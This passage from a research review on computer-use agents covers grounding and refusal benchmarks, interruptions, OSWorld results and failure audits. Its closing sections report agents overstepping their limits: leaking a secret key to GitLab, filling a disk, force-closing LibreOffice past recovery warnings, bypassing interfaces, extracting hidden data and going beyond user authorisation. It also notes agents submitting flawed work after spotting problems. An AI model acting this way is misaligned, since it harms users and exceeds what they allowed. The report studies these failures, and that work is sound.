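| GPT-4o with grounding | General | 47.2% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 62.2% | 67.8% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Specialist | 66.0% | 62.5% | 67.4% | 63.7% |
| Jedi-7B | Specialist | 63.3% | 43.5% | 61.3% | 39.1% |
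| UI-TARS-7B | Specialist | 50.8% | 41.1% | 50.4% | 38.1% |
| SeeClick | Specialist | 38.3% | 25.1% | 34.9% | 22.8% |

On English screens, Jedi was 16 points better than GPT-4o at choosing between similar elements but 26 points worse at refusing when the requested element was absent. Specialist models may be especially prone to this failure because in most of their training examples the right answer is a position. However, one specialist, GUI-Owl-7B, did nearly as well at refusing as the general models.

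The exact refusal rates are less certain. Under the prompt, the output "must be only" coordinates, so a model had to disobey it to refuse. Some models may have detected that the target was missing but given coordinates anyway to follow the prompt. Jedi also refused far more often here than on OSWorld-G, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the examples, the prompt or what counts as a refusal. A developer could make refusing easier by letting the locator answer "not found", which the planner could then act on.

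Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B would refuse requests to locate elements that weren't on the screen. Telling it to list every element before answering raised its refusal rate on English screens only slightly, from 67.8% to 68.5%. Training that included 10,000 screens with similar requests raised the rate to 74.3%, but the model still gave a location for a missing element about a quarter of the time.

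Absent targets are certainly rarer in real use than in this benchmark, though it is unclear how rare. If one request in a hundred referred to something absent, a locator that never refused would lose only one percentage point of click accuracy. But a task with 50 requests would include at least one for an absent target about 40% of the time. Whole agents also have trouble stopping. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that in an earlier test, BLIND-ACT, agents carried on in 60% to 90% of ambiguous, unsafe or impossible situations.

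### Different words and different languages

A person or a planner can describe the same button in many ways, but static tests usually give each target one instruction, or a few that differ in difficulty. To see how much the wording matters, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write three alternatives for each of the 564 instructions in the reworded OSWorld-G, then checked by hand that each alternative meant the same thing as the original.

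| Model | Original wording | At least one of four wordings | All four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.3% | 73.4% | 56.0% |
| BiGrounder-4B | 69.5% | 75.3% | 60.5% |

For 17.4% of the elements, Qwen3-VL-4B was right with some wordings and wrong with others, so it could evidently find them, but not reliably. The share fell to 14.8% for BiGrounder, which was trained on instructions it wrote itself. Each model's ordinary score lies roughly halfway between the share of elements it found with every wording and the share it found with at least one, so that score alone gives little idea of how often the result depends on the wording.

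The alternative wordings all come from one language model and keep the original level of detail. Real users are likely to vary more, by leaving out details, making spelling mistakes or using the wrong name for a feature. The wording from an agent's planner may be closer to the wording in the test, because the planner is also a language model and tends to write clear descriptions.

Changing the language has a smaller effect, at least between English and Chinese. In GUI-HalluBench, most models' scores differed by less than three points between the two languages. Some larger gaps favored English and others favored Chinese. GUI-Actor-7B refused 62.5% of absent targets on English screens and 56.9% on Chinese ones. InternVL3.5-8B, a Chinese general model, chose correctly among look-alikes 58.5% of the time in English and 63.9% in Chinese.

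The gap was much wider when models had to list everything on a screen. Qwen3-VL-8B found 40.2% of the elements on English screens and 74.1% on Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data, noting that models from Chinese companies tend to do better on Chinese screens. However, the elements on the Chinese screens may also have been easier to list. The team collected those screens from popular consumer apps, whereas the English ones come from two existing datasets. Gemini 2.0 also found slightly more elements on the Chinese screens. Testing models on the same apps in both languages would separate the effect of language from that of design.

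Neither result provides much evidence about other languages. Arabic and Hebrew interfaces, for example, often have mirrored layouts, so an instruction that relies on a menu's usual position could fail even if the model reads the text perfectly.

### Pop-ups, moved windows and lost connections

Real computers also interrupt people at work. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, added nine everyday disturbances to the 369 tasks of OSWorld, for a total of 3,321 tasks:

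- *Changes to what the agent sees:* pop-up windows, a different screen resolution, marks like those of a screensaver, subtitles from a media player, and overlapping windows from other applications.
- *Events the agent didn't cause:* an accidental click on a button or menu, and a window that minimises itself.
- *Faults present from the start:* no network connection, and a login screen.

In experiments, even mild disturbances such as pop-ups could substantially reduce the number of tasks an agent completed. Most of these disturbances don't make the task impossible, and a person would deal with a pop-up almost without thinking.

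In its runs, UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on pop-ups even when they didn't cover its target. When the resolution changed or subtitles appeared, some of its clicks landed beside the right element, and with several windows open it sometimes worked in the wrong one. These grounding errors would not have happened on a clean screenshot. A click test could easily measure them by adding a pop-up or subtitles to its existing images and scoring the same targets again.

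In other failures, the agent needed to notice that something unexpected had happened, and sometimes to stop and tell the user. Finding and clicking elements more accurately wouldn't have helped. When an accidental click opened a menu, the agent turned its attention to the menu instead of continuing to create a file. When a window disappeared, it assumed that its own last action had closed it. When it had no network connection, or reached a login that required a password it didn't have, it kept trying until it ran out of steps.

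To address this, Sun and colleagues trained the model in disturbed environments and gave it a second role, the "onlooker", in which it checks the computer before the task starts and summarises what has happened so far. They report improvements across all nine disturbances. Surfer 2 uses a separate checking model for a similar purpose, although it mainly catches tasks that the agent wrongly treats as finished.

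AgentHijack measures what happens when a disturbance occurs, but not how often one does. If a share *q* of real tasks is disturbed, the overall success rate is

(1 − *q*) × *S*<sub>clean</sub> + *q* × *S*<sub>disturbed</sub>.

An agent that completes 60% of clean tasks and 30% of disturbed ones has an overall success rate of 57% if one task in ten is disturbed, and 45% if half are. The right share of disturbed tasks to assume depends on how the computer is used. An agent on a dedicated virtual machine may rarely see a pop-up, while one that shares a laptop with a person will often encounter chat notifications and moved windows.

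The disturbances are realistic, and researchers can change the content of a pop-up or the step at which an accidental click happens. But the benchmark tests each disturbance separately, whereas on a real laptop a notification may well arrive just as the network drops. The runs also allowed only 15 steps, so an agent that lost several steps to a pop-up had little time to recover. A higher limit would probably make agents look more robust to interruptions, though not to missing passwords.

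### Telling what a click changed

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to notice it in the next screenshot, which shows only part of the computer's state. Pillai and colleagues write the full state as

*s<sub>t</sub>* = (*v<sub>t</sub>*, *h<sub>t</sub>*, *p<sub>t</sub>*, *r<sub>t</sub>*, *c<sub>t</sub>*),

where *v* is what is visible, *h* hidden application state such as the clipboard, *p* saved files, *r* running processes, and *c* the context of the task. The model receives a picture of *v* and has to infer the rest. A saved document and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar.

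Desktop-Delta Bench uses recordings of people doing office work on Linux. In 1,550 examples, the model sees a screenshot from just before an action and another from about a second later. It has to say whether the person clicked, dragged, scrolled, typed text or pressed a key combination, and give the details. F1 combines how many actions of a type the model recognises with how often it is right when it names that type, and a perfect score is 1.

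| Model | Average F1 over five types | Click F1 | Drag F1 | Key combination F1 | Exact key combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 33.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 15.2% |
| Holo3.1-35B-A3B | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 2.7% |

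The high scores for clicks are weak evidence that a model understands what changed, because about 71% of the actions are clicks and a model that always answered "click" would get 0.83. Drags and key combinations are better indicators, and even the best models often got these wrong.

In another 463 examples, the model has to put three screenshots from a recording in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, which the model has to identify without being told whether there is one. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with 65.1% correct when all three screenshots came from the same recording and 65.7% when one did not. Claude Opus 4.8 identified up to 97.1% of the screenshots from a different recording, but was much worse at putting the remaining two in order. GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 often seemed not to work out an order.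 In 38% to 46% of their wrong answers, they repeated the order in which the screenshots had appeared.

A good score on whole tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent understands what its actions have changed. Holo3.1 has a reported OSWorld score of about 80%, close to Gemini 3.6 Flash's 83%, but it was far behind Gemini on both parts of this test. Perhaps OSWorld tasks rarely require an agent to reconstruct what happened, or Holo3.1 can do this only in the format it was trained on.

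Desktop-Delta Bench is harder than an agent's real job in one respect. The model must identify which action took place without being told the purpose of the task, whereas an agent knows which action it has just performed and only has to judge whether it worked. A model that fails to guess that someone pressed Ctrl+S might still be able to confirm, after pressing it itself, that the file was saved.

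The test is easier in another respect, because the reviewers discarded 1,182 of the 2,732 recorded actions (43%) when the two screenshots didn't clearly point to one action. An agent has to handle such cases. If it clicks and the screen looks the same a second later, it has to decide whether to wait, click again or try something else, and a second click on a "Send" button may send the message twice.

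## Tests on whole tasks and evidence from real work

An interactive benchmark gives an agent a task in running software and checks the resulting state. The tasks in OSWorld, the best-known interactive benchmark, take a person a median of about two minutes, and leading agents now complete more than 85% of them. In its successor, the median is more than an hour and a half, and leading agents fully complete fewer than half of the tasks. Bad clicks seem to cause only a minority of the failures that researchers have examined. Evidence from agents doing real work is scarce, and much of it comes from the companies that sell the agents.

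### One OSWorld task from start to check

OSWorld runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to an exact starting point. In one of its tasks, the user wants to get rid of all the "tracking things" that Amazon might have saved. It goes like this:

1. A program resets the machine and opens Chrome in a state where the browser holds cookies from Amazon.
2. The agent receives the request and a screenshot. It has to work out that the user means cookies, find the right page in Chrome's settings, and delete Amazon's data.
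3. When the agent stops, a script reads Chrome's cookie database. If it finds no cookie from Amazon, the agent passes.

The script doesn't check how the agent reached the final state, so opening the wrong menu and closing it again only uses up a few steps. But the script checks only for Amazon's cookies, so an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would pass, even though the user would then have to log in to every other site again.

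### From 12% to 86%

The original OSWorld had 369 tasks, 101 of which involved several applications. In 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. By July 2026, leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, as Pillai and colleagues note. According to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026), the benchmark's maintainers fixed faults that users had reported for this release, and they run the models themselves under consistent settings. Eight of the 369 tasks need a Google Drive account that someone has to set up by hand, so many runs use the other 361.

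A June table from R&D World (2026), compiled from the developers' own documents, lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August and led the official ranking of agents that work only from screenshots and have no separate channel for code. The top score among all agents, including those with extra channels, was 90.2%.

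These agents score well above the human score, though the comparison is rough because the people worked on the uncorrected tasks. The ranking of the top agents is less certain, because one percentage point is fewer than four tasks and Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a single run.

### Tasks that take more than an hour

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the first OSWorld.

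One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to charges on a bank site, and look up employee details in an old report. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user, a role played by another language model with a limited set of facts. The team hosts the email, banking and other sites so that they don't change between runs.

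Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints that the final state satisfies, and a task counts as complete only if the final state satisfies all of them. The table below shows some of the original results, with a limit of 500 steps. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Completed | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
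|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | about $195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | about $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | about $50 |

MiniMax M3 looks cheap, but someone would have to check about 22 attempts to find the one that worked. Even with Opus 4.8, they would have to check about five. Checking a finished expense claim takes time, and the table leaves out the cost of that work, which could easily exceed the cost of the model.

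Agents are also less likely to complete longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were also hard for the agents, with an average partial score below 0.3.

Scores have risen quickly since June. Steel, which runs a leaderboard, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% completed and 77.9% partial, but warns that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading, so the result isn't directly comparable with official ones. Vellum, repeating Anthropic's figures, gives completion rates of 39.6% for Opus 5 and 36.1% for Fable 5. OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. Its tests used a subset of the tasks and simulated delays. The changed conditions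 may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it, because the completion rate doubled.

The partial score can make an agent look closer to finishing work than it is. Simular's agent, Sai, has a partial score of 73.0%, only five points below Fable 5.1, but it completed 28.25% of the tasks, 13 points below Fable 5.1. An expense claim with one wrong amount may pass nearly every checkpoint and still be returned for correction.

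### Which failures a click test could have revealed

The XLANG Lab team looked through the agents' runs and concluded that they mostly didn't fail at basic clicking or coding. It describes five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Could a static click test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or lost information | A chat message changes the purchasing rules while the agent is reading another request, and the agent carries on with the old ones | No |
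| Acting too late | A pop-up on a travel site moves before the agent clicks its close button | No, because the click is correct on the screenshot |
| Weak knowledge of the software | A bracket in FreeCAD, a design program, looks plausible but has the wrong geometry | Hardly |
| Skipped checks | The agent submits an expense claim with wrong fields or missing documents | Only where a bad click caused the error |
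| Forgotten details | Exact amounts get lost as the agent moves between applications | No |

The moving pop-up problem involves only clicking, but a static test would still miss it. The agent gives the correct coordinates for the button, but the button moves before the click happens. The agent might succeed with a faster locator, but not with one that is only more accurate.

The team's account is qualitative. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, provide counts for older and mostly shorter tasks. They took 150 runs that five benchmarks, including OSWorld, had scored as failures. Two language models and, for the harder cases, two groups of people judged whether each agent had really failed. For the 122 genuine failures, they then identified the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful:

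- 39.3% were failures to check results or react to them. Most of these agents repeated an action that had no effect.
- 35.2% were planning failures, such as ignoring part of the request or going round in circles.
- 13.9% were failures of execution. Only nine of these 17 runs, or 7.4% of all the genuine failures, involved the wrong coordinates or the wrong control.
- The rest were ambiguous or fitted none of these groups.

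The 7.4% probably understates the role of clicking. Dong and colleagues counted a run as a failure to react when the agent had a workable plan but didn't notice that an action had changed nothing. These runs account for 36 of the 122 failures. Some of the actions may have changed nothing because the click missed, but in other cases the click was evidently fine, as when one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times on a page that kept showing "No Results". If all 36 had started with a missed click, grounding would have played a part in 37% of the failures, so the true share is somewhere between 7% and 37%. The judges also often disagreed about causes. If some of the web agents picked elements from a page's text instead of by sight, they also had fewer chances to misclick.

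Either way, a click test could have predicted only a minority of these failures. Clicking still matters, because agents that can't click fail before they get far enough to forget anything, as GPT-4o did when it had to locate click targets itself. Today's remaining failures are partly a result of progress in grounding, which lets agents get far enough into a task to make other mistakes.

### How small errors add up

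Even a rare error matters when a task has many steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs one. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. Over 20 steps:

- at 95% accuracy per step, the agent completes 36% of tasks
- at 99%, it completes 82%

A four-point gain in accuracy more than doubles the number of finished tasks, which is the best argument for caring about the last few points on a click test. Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0. Over that many steps, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would raise the success rate from 4% to 73%.

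Recovery changes the picture. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the probability becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

An agent with 95% accuracy per step that repairs four out of five of its mistakes (*r* = 0.8) completes 82% of 20-step tasks, the same as an agent with 99% accuracy that repairs none. Teaching an agent to repair four out of five mistakes can therefore raise its completion rate as much as preventing them would, though the repairs take extra steps and time.

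Current agents seem to put little effort into recovery and repair. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs, the two together took up less than 7% of each model's activity. A low share could also mean that there was little to repair, but some agents noticed a problem and then submitted the work anyway.

Errors aren't independent either. A model that mistakes one icon for another will probably do so again, so a second attempt helps less than the formula suggests. Errors also concentrate in certain tasks. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed fewer than one task in a million. It completed a fifth of the tasks, so it must have done some perfectly and others very badly.

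### Wrong verdicts and easy routes

Interactive benchmarks can record failures that are not the agent's fault. This was true of 15.3% of the 150 failures that Dong and colleagues examined. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the script rejected the result, and in seven the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Some web tasks failed because a search engine was down or because the site showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

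For OSWorld, the scripts wrongly rejected eight of the 57 failed runs in the audit, or 14%, even though the runs came from the corrected release. If the same share of failures were wrong for an agent that scores 86%, its true score would be about two points higher. The share could well be larger for strong agents, since they make fewer real mistakes. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they did not measure how often scripts pass work that they should reject, as happened in the cookie task.

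Epoch AI found in its earlier analysis of the first OSWorld that an agent can do many of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal or running a script, so a good score doesn't necessarily show that it can use a graphical interface. Some instructions are unclear, and some tasks depend on live websites that change over time.

The maintainers have answered part of this objection. OSWorld-Verified fixed many reported faults, and OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own websites. For OSWorld 2.0, two people completed every task, and the team looked for ways to get credit without doing the work. For example, if the script for a task about the shortest walking route checked only the stops, a driving route would also pass. The official ranking also has a separate category for agents without a code channel. Andreux and colleagues tested Surfer 2 in that category because they thought code could inflate scores through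 shortcuts. But an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands, so the category doesn't fully answer the objection.

Tests on live websites are harder to repair. Andreux and colleagues used only 590 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because changes to the sites can make tasks obsolete, so their 97.1% is a score on the tasks that still worked. *Online-Mind2Web* (2025) tested several web agents on 300 newer tasks on live sites and had people check the results. Most of the agents did far worse than the success rates reported on WebVoyager had suggested. Easy tasks and lenient automatic judges had inflated the earlier rates.

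Besides ordinary tasks, *ProBench* (2025), a test for phone agents, includes some that the agent passes only if it went through the required steps, because the final screen may not show everything that matters. If a user wants the cheapest of several offers, for example, the last screen may show an order but not whether the agent compared the prices. But judging the process can penalise a good solution that the test's designers didn't think of. A sensible compromise is to allow any route but check for harm along the way, as OSWorld 2.0 does for some of its tasks.

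### Code instead of clicks

If an agent can do much of its work in a terminal, clicking may not matter much in the long run. Code is more precise than clicking, and one command can rename a thousand files. Programs can also let agents call their functions directly, through an application programming interface (API) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models. On this view, GUI grounding is needed only until software makers provide such connections.

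Agents have already moved some way in this direction. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, commands and clicks are the two most common actions Alibaba's agent takes on a computer. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that gives a model shell commands as well as a mouse and keyboard on OSWorld 2.0.

The results don't yet favor using code instead of the screen, though. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks than Opus 4.7, which split its effort equally between code and the interface (about 37% each). This is only weak evidence against code, because GPT-5.5 cost less per attempt and the two models differ in other ways. The individual failures are more informative. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below it. Rules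 that a program enforces on screen may not apply when its files are edited directly. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed an approval and also failed the task.

Andreux and colleagues point out that many programs offer no API or MCP connection, so a model can use them only through the interface. An old reimbursement portal, a government form or a supplier's website is unlikely to get such a connection soon. OpenAI uses the same argument to market GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company presents the model as a way to avoid building a separate integration for every application.

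Agents don't always use a direct connection to software when they have one. OSWorld-MCP, a variant of OSWorld, lets agents call tools as well as click. With a limit of 50 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 43.3% of the tasks and had a tool invocation rate of only 36.6%. That model is from 2025, and newer ones have probably learned to use tools more often.

Agents will most likely use code for bulk work and file handling, and click only in programs they can't control any other way. They may then click less often, but on older and more unusual screens than those in most tests. Clicks were still the most common action in the OSWorld 2.0 runs, at 27.4%, slightly ahead of terminal commands at 24.7%.

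### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real work by giving agents projects that freelancers were paid to do. It measures how often reviewers judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

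The share of successful projects rose from one in 40 to two in five within 13 months, but this can't be read as progress in using interfaces because the reviewers judge the finished product, not the clicks that produced it. An agent may write code that draws an image without ever opening a drawing program. It may also operate every program perfectly and still deliver something that no client would want. GPT-6 Astra found 92.7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, a higher share than Claude Fable 5, but succeeded on only half as many projects as Fable 5.2. This comparison is imperfect because the Claude models are two versions apart and Anthropic published the figures for its competitor. Even so, a model that rarely misses a button can clearly still fail for many other reasons.

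The index also covers work in which a failure wastes little more than time, because a client can look at a bad design and reject it. When an agent works in someone's email or bank account, the owner can't reject its mistakes in the same way, because its actions have already taken effect.

### Deployed agents and mistakes that can't be undone

The most useful evidence on deployed agents would be data on how many tasks people give them, what share the agents complete, and what damage they do. Developers have published very little such data. Most of the available evidence comes from tests that resemble deployment in some way.

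The MAI-UI Team tested Alibaba's agent on physical phones, with more than 400 tasks in over 100 real apps. The agent completed 92.2% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 84.7%. The team writes that models which do well in simulation often fail on real devices. But Opus 4.8 scored lower, 67.5%, on the simulated benchmark MobileWorld. The two sets of tasks therefore can't be equally hard, and the scores don't show how much difficulty real phones add. The team also trained its own agent on real phones, which probably helped it on this test.

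OpenAI has started to build tests from its customers' work. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning the workflows of Ironclad, which makes contract-management software, into tasks for training and evaluation. This should make the tests more realistic, but a model trained on one firm's workflows may do better there than elsewhere.

The clearest examples of harm come from OSWorld 2.0, whose authors checked a subset of tasks for side effects:

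- An agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, along with a file that contained a secret access key.
- Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free disk space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and ended up with no space at all.
- A third met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly shut down LibreOffice by force, and ignored the warnings about recovering documents.

Across 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Bypassing the interface isn't always harmful, but it can skip warnings meant to prevent accidents. None of the three mistakes above was a bad click. The first can't be undone, because anyone who copied the key still has it, and the owner can only replace it.

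Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond what the user authorised when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, but this is only one test, run by the models' developer. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for malicious use of computer-use agents, which concerns harmful requests from people more than an agent's own accidents.

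A success rate can't show whether such accidents are acceptable, because it counts harmless and costly failures the same way. Suppose an agent saves its owner $50 on each task it completes and completes 80% of them, for an average saving of $40 per attempt. If one attempt in 200 causes $10,000 of damage, the average loss is $50 per attempt, and the owner would be better off without the agent. A tester would need hundreds of runs to detect a problem this rare, and OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks.

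Developers can reduce the risk by making agents stop before serious actions. Alibaba's agent, for example, has an action for asking the user, which it should use before payments and other consequential steps. This protects the user when the agent correctly identifies what it is about to do. It doesn't help against a slip like the mistaken "Pay now" click mentioned earlier, because the agent doesn't identify that click as a payment. Click accuracy then matters a great deal, unless the program itself asks for confirmation.
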